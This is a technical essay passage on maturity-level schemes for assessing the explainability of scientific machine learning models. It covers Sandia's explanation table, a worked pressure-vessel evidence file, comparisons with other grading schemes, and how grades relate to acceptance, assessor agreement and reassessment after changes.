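Grades also remain matters of judgement. Hills, Witkowski and colleagues (2013), in *Development of a fourth generation predictive capability maturity model*, call PCMM an expert elicitation tool, meaning a structured way of collecting what experts think. *Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough* (2026) still refers to PCMM, describing it as a quick way to assess a simulation's strengths and weaknesses.

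### Adapting the scheme to scientific machine learning

PCMM doesn't fit machine learning directly. Scientists build a simulation from known equations and use data to adjust and test it. A machine learning model starts from data, so it has no equation to verify the solution against and no geometry to represent.

Sandia adapted the scheme in stages. *Credibility in Scientific Machine Learning* (Sandia National Laboratories, 2021) describes a project that used PCMM as a guide but concentrated on training data quality and uncertainty. In *Scientific ML for National Security*, Oldfield (2023) presented a revised set of elements that included interpretability and explainability, but no levels. The revision replaced geometry with data representation, and physics with "domain aware", which covers the scientific knowledge a model should preserve. It також combined the two kinds of verification into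 one element and kept validation and uncertainty. In May 2024, Acquesta said explainability was added because the machine learning community had made it a priority as a way to build trust, so somebody also had to evaluate how mature the explanation methods were.

Goode, Acquesta and their colleagues then wrote levels for this element. They designed the levels for scientific machine learning, which uses machine learning in place of a simulation, alongside one, or as a faster imitation of one. In one of their examples, equations describe how an epidemic spreads, and a neural network learns the effect of quarantine, which the equations leave out. Acquesta regards scientific machine learning as the most natural place to start because Sandia has about 30 years' experience judging simulations. The field also suits explanations because experts often know how some quantities should be related and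 can check whether an explanation agrees.

### The explanation table

Goode and colleagues presented the following levels in August 2024. The cells below are condensed.

| Element | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consequence of the decision | Low | Moderate | High | High |
| Impact of the model | Minimal | Some | High | The model makes the decision |
| Interpretable or black-box model | No need to say why a more complex model is better | Partial answer | Full answer | Rigorous answer |
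| Interpretations and explanations | None applied | Some applied, local or global or both | Local and global, applied and assessed | Local and global, comprehensively applied and assessed |
| Level of review | Judgement only | Some informal peer review within the institution | Formal independent review within the institution, outside the team | Independent review from outside the institution |
| Assumptions that the model uses scientifically reasonable relationships | The team relies on them | Many strong ones | Some | No significant ones |

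The first two rows set the required level, and assessors grade the other four. As in PCMM, assessors check whether the team has met each requirement, whatever method it used. A team may use SHAP, a surrogate, counterfactuals or a method that doesn't exist yet, which keeps the table from going out of date as methods change. The drawback is that two assessors may disagree about what counts as "assessed".

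At level 0, a team needs no evidence beyond its own judgement. The table below lists evidence that could satisfy the higher levels. These examples draw on the tests in earlier sections, and Goode and colleagues don't prescribe them.

| Element | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Justification for a black box | A memo naming something useful that a simple model can't do | Results for both kinds of model on the same unseen cases | The same comparison with equal care given to both models, enough cases to tell them apart, and missed failures counted separately |
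| Explanations | SHAP values for a few cases | Explanations of single cases and of the whole model, with a fidelity score and repeated runs | Checks on the fidelity score itself, tests of the changes the decision concerns, separate tests for groups that might fail, and a trial with the people who decide |
| Review | A colleague's comments on a draft | A signed report from another department, with the team's replies | A report by an outside body that ran the model and the explanation software itself |
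| Assumptions | A list of assumptions that nobody has tested | Tests of the assumptions most likely to change the decision | Tests of every assumption that could change the decision |

For explanations, the important step is from level 1 to level 2, because level 2 is the first that requires anyone to check them. A team can reach level 1 by running explanation software and keeping the output, even if every explanation is false. The step from level 2 to level 3 depends on the word "comprehensively", which Goode and colleagues don't define, so a team should agree with its assessors on a list of tests before it starts.

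The table has no separate row for whether explanations help people decide. A trial with users fits best under "assessed", but an assessor could reasonably award level 2 without such a trial.

Organisations outside science could use most of the table unchanged. A lender or a hospital can justify a complex model, test its explanations and arrange a review without knowing any physics. The row on assumptions is harder to transfer, because an engineer can compare a model's use of wall thickness with the formula for stress, but lenders have no formula for how time at an address should affect the risk of default. They would need a different test of what is reasonable, such as whether the relationship holds in later years and whether the factor is a proxy for one that the law forbids. The table would also need new wording to cover explanations of language models, because a chain of thought concerns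 a single answer and nobody has settled what a global explanation of such a model would contain.

Goode and colleagues ask what would have to change for machine learning in general but don't answer the question. They believe such requirements matter beyond scientific uses.

### Grading an evidence file for the vessel

Suppose the operator of the pressure vessels has bought the model and can only enter features and read off risks. When the model's prediction takes a vessel out of service, an engineer reads the explanation, orders one repair and puts the vessel back under pressure. Nobody runs the model again or measures the wall. This use requires level 3 in every row, because a wrong repair could kill someone and the choice of repair rests entirely on the model and its explanation.

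The team's file earns the following grades.

| Element | What the file contains | Grade | Short of level 3 by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Justification for a black box | A memo pointing out that the model ranks withdrawn vessels by urgency, which the rule "withdraw if the wall is thin" can't do | 1 | 2 |
| Explanations | Shapley values for each withdrawn vessel and for the whole model, deletion and insertion scores, and repeated runs | 2 | 1 |
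| Review | A formal report by engineers from another of the operator's plants | 2 | 1 |
| Assumptions | A list of four assumptions, none of them tested | 1 | 2 |

The summary that Oberkampf and colleagues recommend would be 1, 1.5 and 2.

#### Justification: grade 1

The memo is only a partial answer. It gives a true reason for preferring the model to one simple rule, but it doesn't discuss other interpretable models or any record of real failures.

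To close the gap, the team should first look for an interpretable model that can also rank vessels. They could find one by running the existing model on all eight combinations of features. A decision tree that splits on the wall and then on vibration gives the same outputs as the existing model, so the operator could use the tree and would no longer have to justify a black box.

A model with dozens of continuous readings would have too many combinations to list, so the team would have to compare it with the best interpretable models it could build, using records of vessels that did and didn't fail. A gap of only one percentage point, as in the earlier comparison on 1,000 cases, would not be a rigorous answer, because chance could explain it.

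#### Explanations: grade 2

The file covers single vessels as well as the whole model. For the vessel with all three features, the shares are 0.5 for the wall, 0.3 for vibration and 0 for age. Their averages over the eight combinations are 0.175, 0.075 and 0. The ranking gets the highest possible score on deletion and insertion, and it stays the same when the team repeats the runs. The team has applied and assessed its explanations, so it meets level 2.

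Yet the explanation can mislead the engineer, because Shapley values don't predict the effect of a single repair. If she subtracts each share separately from the risk of 0.9, she will expect a risk of 0.4 after mending the wall and 0.6 after removing the vibration, and wrongly conclude that neither repair is enough. The grade is still correct, because it records that the team assessed the explanation. The team did so, but with measures that don't test the effect of a repair.

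The team still needs to test the explanation on the repairs themselves. They would find the error at once and could replace the shares with a counterfactual, such as "Mend the wall and the risk falls to 0.1." That statement is true for all four combinations of features that lead to withdrawal. Testing a larger model would require a random sample, such as the 299 failure-free cases that support a 1% limit on the failure rate. The team should then run a trial to see whether the new explanation improves engineers' decisions.

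#### Review: grade 2

The reviewers work for the operator but not on the team, and they wrote a formal report. Level 3 requires independent reviewers from outside the institution, such as an inspection company with no stake in the sale of the model. A consultant hired by the supplier would be from outside the operator but have an interest in the result.

The contract has to let the reviewers run the model, or they can only read what the team has written. The operator should also leave this step until last, because reviewers who saw the current file would have to review it again once the team had replaced the explanation.

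#### Assumptions: grade 1

The team lists four assumptions:

- A value of zero is a sensible stand-in for an absent feature.
- The three features vary independently.
- Vibration is harmless when the wall is sound.
- Age adds no risk once the condition of the wall is known.

The first two assumptions concern the explanation software. The team can test them easily by using real vessels as the background and checking which combinations occur in the fleet. The other two concern real vessels, and both could be false. For example, vibration can crack a weld in a wall of full thickness. Running the model can show only that the model makes these assumptions. The team needs failure records, physical tests or a validated simulation of stress and fatigue to find out whether they are true.

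A plant that loses one vessel in ten years may never collect enough failures to reach level 3 in this row. The operator could instead lower the required level to 2 by having an engineer measure the wall and inspect the welds before any vessel returns to service. The consequence would stay high, but the decision would no longer depend on the model alone. Explanations and review would then meet the requirement, and the other two rows would each be one level short. The operator would still have to replace the misleading shares, because nobody could tell from the grades in the file that they are wrong.

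### An unfinished proposal

The explanation table comes from slides for an August 2024 talk and a March 2025 poster, both of which label the levels "current state". Sandia has not issued the table as a standard. The poster, *Evaluating the Maturity Level of Scientific Machine Learning Explainability* by Goode, Acquesta and colleagues, keeps the main considerations from 2024, including the point that a team's assumptions depend on the soundness of its explanation method.

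In 2024 the Sandia researchers acknowledged several difficulties. The line between interpretability and explainability was blurry, the field was changing quickly, there were no agreed standards for explanations, and researchers paid little attention to assessing them. By 2025 they saw slowly growing interest in assessment and wanted to develop new methods of their own, including ways to measure fidelity. They also planned to revise the requirements in response to feedback and worked examples. One of their open questions is what lessons the long use of statistical models in high-consequence decisions offers for machine learning.

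Sandia doesn't appear to have published a later version of the table, or a trial in which assessors graded real explanations with it. *Ensure machine learning results are accurate*, an article in Sandia News, reports that a team tested and refined the wider framework on a broad set of prototype examples. One of the framework's six questions is whether a model's solutions are explainable to its customers, but the article gives no grades for explanations. In an abstract in ASME's *Methods for Uncertainty Quantification, Sensitivity Analysis, and Prediction 2*, Uma Balakrishnan of Sandia describes using SHAP to interpret models of turbulence. The abstract presents SHAP as a way to increase trust and mentions no maturity level.

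Without a trial, nobody knows whether two assessors would give the same file the same grades, or whether files with higher grades contain better explanations. A small experiment could answer the first question by having several assessors grade the same files separately and comparing their grades. Answering the second would require models with known formulas, like the vessel's, so that the explanations could be checked directly.

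Researchers have also begun to develop good practice for scientific machine learning as a whole. They use "trustworthiness" to mean mathematical rigour, physical consistency and reliable computation, whereas in discussions of AI in society it also covers ethics and effects on people. The explanation table covers physical consistency in its row on assumptions. It has no row for reliable computation, which other elements of Sandia's framework cover, so a high grade for explanations can't make up for unreliable software or poor data.

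Good-practice standards in fields such as biology and engineering also ask modellers to document a model's limits, its uncertainties and the choices behind it. Oberkampf and colleagues left documentation out of PCMM's grades, reasoning that it proves the evidence exists but doesn't measure how good it is, though they still considered it important for high-consequence systems. The vessel's file should therefore record the versions of the model and the explanation software, every test the team ran and the reason for each grade. Otherwise an outside reviewer can't tell whether the grades still apply after the supplier's next update.

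## Whether graded levels can settle acceptance

The vessel's evidence file received grades of 1, 2, 2 and 1 on a scale from 0 to 3, but its explanation would mislead the engineer choosing a repair. An operator who reads only the grades can't see this. Whether grades can help decide if an explanation is acceptable depends on what they measure and how assessors combine them, and other schemes handle both differently.

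### What other schemes grade

Sandia researchers also helped write a broader scheme that covers whole AI systems. *The Trust Calibration Maturity Model for Characterizing and Communicating Trustworthiness* (Steinmetz, Naugle and colleagues, 2025) grades a system for one stated task on five dimensions: performance, bias and robustness, transparency, safety and security, and usability. The levels run from 1 (not addressed) to 4 (comprehensive), and a system must meet every criterion for a level to reach it. The scheme does not combine the five grades into one score.

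Explanations fall under transparency. At level 2, users can form a rough idea of how the system produced an output. At level 3, their idea is approximate but faithful, and someone has systematically examined how the system works. Level 4 requires an accurate idea and tests with users.

Steinmetz and colleagues gave ChatGPT, running GPT-4, a transparency grade of 1 as a tool for answering nuclear science questions for an analyst who checks compliance with nonproliferation agreements. ChatGPT explains its answers on request, but users can't inspect the model's weights. PhaseNet, a neural network that detects the arrival of earthquake waves in sensor recordings, got a 2 because expert users can examine its weights and training and experiment with it. Steinmetz and colleagues didn't base either grade on checking whether an explanation was true.

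NASA-STD-7009, NASA's standard for models and simulations, has no grade for explanations. Its 2008 version grades eight factors from 0 to 4, including a model's use history and the qualifications of the people who work with it. Sandia's explanation table leaves out both, though they could matter for explanations. For example, software that has been right about hundreds of past repairs has a record that a new product lacks.

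A scheme written specifically for explainability is MM4XAI-AE. Muñoz-Ordóñez, Cobos and colleagues (2025), in *A Maturity Model for Practical Explainability in Artificial Intelligence-Based Applications*, define four levels and apply them to thirteen published AI applications. Assessors answer yes or no to 23 indicators, and a formula turns the answers into a score:

$$\text{EMS} = \sum_{i=1}^{23} \theta_i I_i,$$

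where $I_i$ is 1 if the application meets indicator $i$ and 0 otherwise, and $\theta_i$ is the number of points for that indicator.

| Level | Indicators | Points for each | Score that earns the level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, operational | 4 | 2.5 | Below 10 |
| 2, justified | 12 | 1.67 | 10 to below 30 |
| 3, formalised | 3 | 10 | 30 to below 60 |
| 4, managed | 4 | 10 | 60 to 100 |

The early indicators cover ordinary good practice, such as reporting at least three performance measures and dealing with missing data. The later ones cover whether the team stated the purpose of its explanations, chose a method suited to the data, looked for bias and adopted a comprehensive set of explanation tools. None covers whether anyone tested the explanations for fidelity or stability.

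Four experts graded the applications from the published papers. Two applications reached level 1, five reached level 2, two reached level 3 and four reached level 4. A system for predicting equipment failures reached level 4 with 72.5 points, although the experts gave it no credit for handling missing data or outliers, or for identifying bias in the data.

Muñoz-Ordóñez and colleagues link their levels to the PAG-XAI index, which their co-author Francisco Herrera proposed earlier. Its three dimensions are practicality, which is how useful explanations are in real settings; auditability, which is how well people can check and trace a system's decisions; and governance, which covers the ethical and policy standards an organisation applies. Auditability comes closest to testing whether an explanation is true. Muñoz-Ordóñez and colleagues associate their top level with advanced validation, but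 none of that level's indicators requires a team to validate an explanation.

### What levels do well

Levels give people a shared set of requirements. An operator can write "level 2 for explanations, level 3 for review" into a contract before the supplier starts work, and both sides can then check the same list. For *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) interviewed six experts about a similar scheme for outside assessors. One thought it would help organisations agree on what good work looks like. Interviewees reported that current standards tend to be internal and improvised.

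Levels can also expose gaps that an overall impression would miss. Vasquez, Terven and Garay-Jiménez (2026), in *RAIL*, used a language model to rate how close the work in ten graduate theses was to practical use, on a scale from 1 to 9. In a single overall judgement, the model gave a thesis on detecting tomatoes a 5. When separate runs of the same model each assessed one dimension, the data quality run found a sentence saying that the real validation data were unbalanced, which lowered the grade to 4.

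Finally, levels help teams match their effort to the consequences. Steinmetz and colleagues observe that a nonproliferation analyst needs more from a system than a curious student does, and that level 1, 2 or 3 will often be the right target. Without such a scale, a team might spend months on explanations that nobody acts on and have no time left for the explanation used to decide on a repair.

### When a high grade accompanies a bad result

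These benefits all concern planning and communication. The most serious objection to using levels for acceptance is that a high level may show only that a team ran its tests, not that the explanation passed them. Steinmetz and colleagues acknowledge that in their scheme, a high grade for performance means that people know how well the system performs, even if it performs badly. Their PhaseNet system received a 3 for performance with a recall of 0.80 ± 0.05, so it misses about a fifth of the wave arrivals. A seismologist can't tell from the grade whether that is acceptable.

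Defenders of levels can reply that the grade is deliberately kept separate from the result. A team that tests its explanations and finds them false has done what the scheme requires. If a bad result lowered the grade, teams would have a reason to avoid looking for one. This is a good defence of grading the work, but it means the result has to be reported separately.

Kim and colleagues grade process and outcome in separate rows. For an AI system's fit with an organisation's existing work, for example, the process row records whether the team studied that work, and the outcome row records whether the system fits in. For the vessel, the explanation could get a high process grade because the team measured deletion, insertion and stability, but a low outcome grade because it gives the wrong answer about repairs. Kim and colleagues tried the scheme on two real systems but collected no information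 on outcomes such as model performance, so they have tested mainly the process rows.

Steinmetz and colleagues' scheme is less successful in putting two requirements in one row. Level 3 for transparency requires both a systematic examination of the system and a faithful understanding among users. A system that stays at level 2 may have failed either requirement, and the grade doesn't show which. Oberkampf and colleagues had criticised older scales for the same ambiguity.

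### Combining the grades

The minimum of the vessel's four grades is 1 and their mean is 1.5. Each hides something that the operator needs to know.

The minimum shows that at least one row is weak, but not which one or how many. It can also stay the same after the most valuable work. If the team tested the repairs, found the error, replaced the explanation and earned a 3 in that row, the minimum would still be 1 because the justification and assumptions would not have changed.

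The mean lets strong rows make up for weak ones. A file graded 0, 0, 3 and 3 also averages 1.5, although it contains no justification for the black box and no explanations. Its outside reviewers and well-tested assumptions can't make up for the missing explanations.

The mean is also a problem because the grades are ordinal. They rank the evidence, but nobody has shown that the step from 0 to 1 is as large as the step from 2 to 3. This matters, for example, when comparing the vessel's file with one graded 3, 1, 1 and 0. Renumbering the levels 0, 1, 2 and 6 would keep them in the same order but treat the last step as larger.

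| File | Mean with levels 0, 1, 2, 3 | Mean with levels 0, 1, 2, 6 | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vessel: 1, 2, 2, 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Other: 3, 1, 1, 0 | 1.25 | 2.0 | 0 |

The other file now has the higher mean, though neither file has changed. The vessel's file has the higher minimum under both numberings because the minimum depends only on the order of the levels.

Averages shouldn't decide acceptance. Their best use is to help a manager track one system's progress over time, which is reasonable if the scale and the assessors stay the same.

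Under MM4XAI-AE, an application that meets the first 16 indicators and none of the others scores exactly 30, which earns level 3, the level meant for systems with interpretability techniques. Yet none of those 16 indicators requires an explanation method. One of the thirteen applications, a model that predicts where amphibians live, met 15 of them and scored 28.4. Deploying it as a service for users would have added the missing points and moved it to level 3 without any explanations. Conversely, an application that meets only the last seven indicators scores 70 and earns level 4.

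With so few rows, the operator doesn't need a summary. The list "1, 2, 2, 1, where the use requires 3, 3, 3, 3" fits on one line and shows where work is missing. But a colleague's untested note that reads "mend the wall" would get a lower grade for explanations than the current file, even though the note would be right.

### Whether assessors would agree

Three of Kim and colleagues' six experts warned that assessors could make mistakes because of their skills, inconsistent judgements or uncertainty about what information they need. Two others did not see the process as prone to error.

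None of the papers proposing these schemes measures how often human assessors agree on a grade. Steinmetz and colleagues acknowledge that their broad criteria leave room for subjective judgement. Muñoz-Ordóñez and colleagues accept that several evaluators should confirm each application's scores. In their own results, a single indicator can change a system's level. Their table gives a system for detecting tuberculosis 9.17 points and level 1, with no credit for using validated code from others. Their text says that the system met this indicator, which would add 2.5 points and raise it to level 2.

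The choice of scale can matter as much as the choice of assessor. Vasquez and colleagues had a language model grade the same ten theses on two scales that run from 1 to 9. The average was 4.7 on NASA's original technology readiness scale and 6.2 on a version adapted for AI. The study had no expert grades for comparison, so it can't show which average was closer to the truth. Vasquez and colleagues also cite an earlier test in which a language model exactly matched experts' readiness levels on four of eight prototypes.

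Supporters of graded levels can fairly answer that people also disagree without them, and that written criteria at least show what they disagree about. If one assessor gives a 2 for explanations and another gives a 1, they can look for the test that only one of them counted. An organisation should have two people grade each file separately before they talk, and use the lower grade until they resolve the difference.

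It should also allow for agreement by chance. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, does this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the share of files on which two assessors agree and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. If they agree on 40 of 50 files, $p_o$ is 0.8, which sounds good. But if each of them awards level 1 to 70% of the files and level 2 to the rest, chance alone gives $0.7^2 + 0.3^2 = 0.58$, and kappa is only about 0.52. In the Sandia table, where checking starts at level 2, they would disagree on ten of the 50 files about whether enough checking had taken place.

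### Working to the checklist

Teams that know the criteria may do whatever earns the grade with the least effort. MM4XAI-AE gives ten points for adopting a comprehensive set of explanation tools, as many as it gives for all four level 1 indicators together. A team can earn many of those points by installing software whose output nobody checks. Kim and colleagues raise the related concern that organisations may go through an assessment mainly to appear compliant. They suggest studying whether publishing the reports would discourage this.

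However, working to a checklist does no harm if the items are worth doing. To show that its explanation correctly predicts the effect of 299 randomly chosen repairs, a team has to find out whether it does. The risk of harm is greatest for items that only require something to exist, such as a tool, a document or a meeting. An assessor can reduce the risk further by choosing the test cases and keeping them from the team until the explanation software is final.

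A checklist could still reward work that makes no difference. None of the papers on these schemes tests whether systems with higher grades cause fewer errors, or whether their explanations are more often true. Kim and colleagues assume that good processes tend to produce good systems, and say that proving this would take long studies across several fields. Until someone tests this for explanations, a high grade is a reason to take the test results seriously, but no one can say how much less likely errors are when the grade is high.

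### Thresholds, arguments and outside review

A pass/fail threshold, such as a 5% limit on reversed decisions, applies directly to the result. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026) adds a useful status between pass and fail, called unresolved. A claim about a rate is supported only if the upper confidence bound is no higher than a limit the team set before the test. If the bound is higher, the claim is unresolved, and nobody may treat it as safe. For a 1% limit on misleading repairs, 60 cases without a failure leave the claim unresolved, since at 95% confidence the true rate could still be as high as about 4.9%.

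Srivastava is an independent researcher working alone, and nobody has tested whether the proposal improves decisions. But its rule on thresholds rests on ordinary statistics, and a team can adopt that rule without the rest of the proposal. A threshold still doesn't show whether the cases were representative or whether the tester had an interest in the outcome.

An assurance case sets out the whole argument for a decision. It starts with a claim, divides it into smaller claims, and gives evidence for each. For the vessel, the main claim might be that an engineer who follows the explanation will return only safe vessels to service. It depends on at least these claims:

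- The recommended repair brings the model's risk down to 0.2 or less. The team can show this by running the model.
- A vessel that the model rates at 0.2 or less is safe in reality. The file has no evidence for this, because nobody has tested the assumptions about vibration and age.
- Engineers understand the explanation and carry out the repair it names. This needs a trial with engineers.
- The model and the software are still the versions that the team tested.

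The maturity table gives the untested assumptions a 1. The assurance case also shows what depends on them, since the main claim fails without the second claim, however well the team supports the others. The weakness of an assurance case is that its author chooses the claims and can leave out an awkward one. A well-written case can persuade people for the same reasons a plausible explanation can. Someone else should therefore read it to look for a missing claim or a way the main claim could be false.

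That is one job for an independent reviewer. Srivastava's scale of independence runs from the team that built the system to an outside party with no commercial stake in the result, though Srivastava notes that independence doesn't make evidence correct. Reviewers also need access to the system. In Kim and colleagues' scheme, the lowest overall rating means that assessors didn't have enough access to evaluate the system, which separates such systems from those that were evaluated and failed. The same distinction would help an operator whose supplier won't let reviewers run the model. Companies may resist any outside review. One of the six experts, a lawyer at a large car company, couldn't imagine any organisation they had worked with agreeing to it.

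### Accepting, restricting or rejecting an explanation

These methods work best together, provided each is used for its own question. Srivastava records the test result, the assessment of the evidence and the decision separately, so that a good entry in one can't substitute for a missing entry in another. Maturity grades belong in the assessment of the evidence. The table applies the three records to different uses of the vessel's explanations.

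| Explanation and use | Test result | Evidence | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values, to help a developer look for false patterns | Highest possible deletion and insertion scores; same ranking on repeated runs | Enough for a use with low consequences | Accept |
| "Mend the wall and the risk falls to 0.1", to choose a repair | Correct for every combination of features that leads to withdrawal | Complete for the model, missing for real vessels and for users | Restrict |
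| Shapley values, to choose a repair | Wrongly imply that no single repair is enough | The model's own outputs contradict the explanation | Reject |

In this arrangement, a low grade can prevent acceptance, but a high grade isn't enough for it. If the tests show that an explanation gives the wrong answer for the decision, the team should reject it for that use, even if every row is at level 3. If the tests found no errors but the evidence falls short of the required level, the result is unresolved. The team should accept an explanation only if it passes the threshold and there is enough evidence to believe that result. Similarly, the software built by Vasquez and colleagues lets the final reviewer lower the combined grade but not raise it.

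Restriction is the hardest of the three decisions because it's easy to choose a limit that doesn't prevent the harm. Using the explanation on only a tenth of the vessels would reduce the number of mistakes, but a worker beside one of those vessels would be no safer. For serious harms, Srivastava requires a restriction to name a control outside the model that stops the harm from reaching people, and requires evidence that the control works. For the vessel, the control could be an inspection of the wall and welds before anyone restores pressure. The operator could test it by adding vessels with known defects to the inspectors' normal workload and counting how many they miss.

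The operator can reject an explanation and still use the model to withdraw vessels, while hiding the Shapley values from the engineers who choose repairs and having them rely on measurements instead. The team can correct the explanation and test it again. Under Srivastava's scheme, if the person in charge lacks the authority to accept the remaining risk, the decision goes to someone who has it.

The record of an acceptance should state who made it, what use it covers and when it expires. For a high-consequence use, Srivastava would not let either the person who ran the evaluation or the manager who benefits from the system approve it.

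### Which changes require reassessment

Repeating every test after every change would be wasteful, so Srivastava asks teams to record which components each piece of evidence depends on, and how strongly. The size of a change then determines what they have to do.

| Dependence on the changed component | Patch | Minor change | Major change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | Review | Retest | Invalid |
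| Relevant | No effect | Review | Retest |
| Peripheral | No effect | No effect | Review |

In a review, someone confirms that the evidence still holds. If a retest is due, the team may not base new decisions on the evidence until it repeats the test, though an existing approval can continue until a stated deadline. Invalid evidence no longer supports the claim. These entries are suggested defaults, and an operator with more at stake could make them stricter.

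An update that looks small can make an explanation false. Suppose an update replaces $f$ with $f^*$, the altered formula that gives the same risks as $f$ throughout the fleet where age always matches the wall. The supplier might call this a patch, but mending a wall would now leave the risk at 0.6, so "Mend the wall and the risk falls to 0.1" would be false for every vessel that the model withdraws. A reviewer would miss this by comparing outputs only for the existing fleet, so the review also has to compare outputs for vessels with mended walls.

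An explanation can also go out of date while the model stays the same. If the operator raises the limit for withdrawal from 0.2 to 0.3, removing the vibration becomes enough to return a vessel with all three features to service, so advice that only mending the wall will do so is wrong. A new vessel design needs its own tests, and the operator can restrict the explanation to older designs until they are complete. A new screen layout doesn't affect the fidelity results, but the team should repeat its trial with engineers, who may read the new display differently.

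Many small updates can add up to a large one without any of them triggering a retest. Srivastava's table doesn't cover this, and he lets each organisation set its own limit on accumulated changes. The vessel's operator could require a full retest after a fixed number of patches or after a year, whichever comes first.
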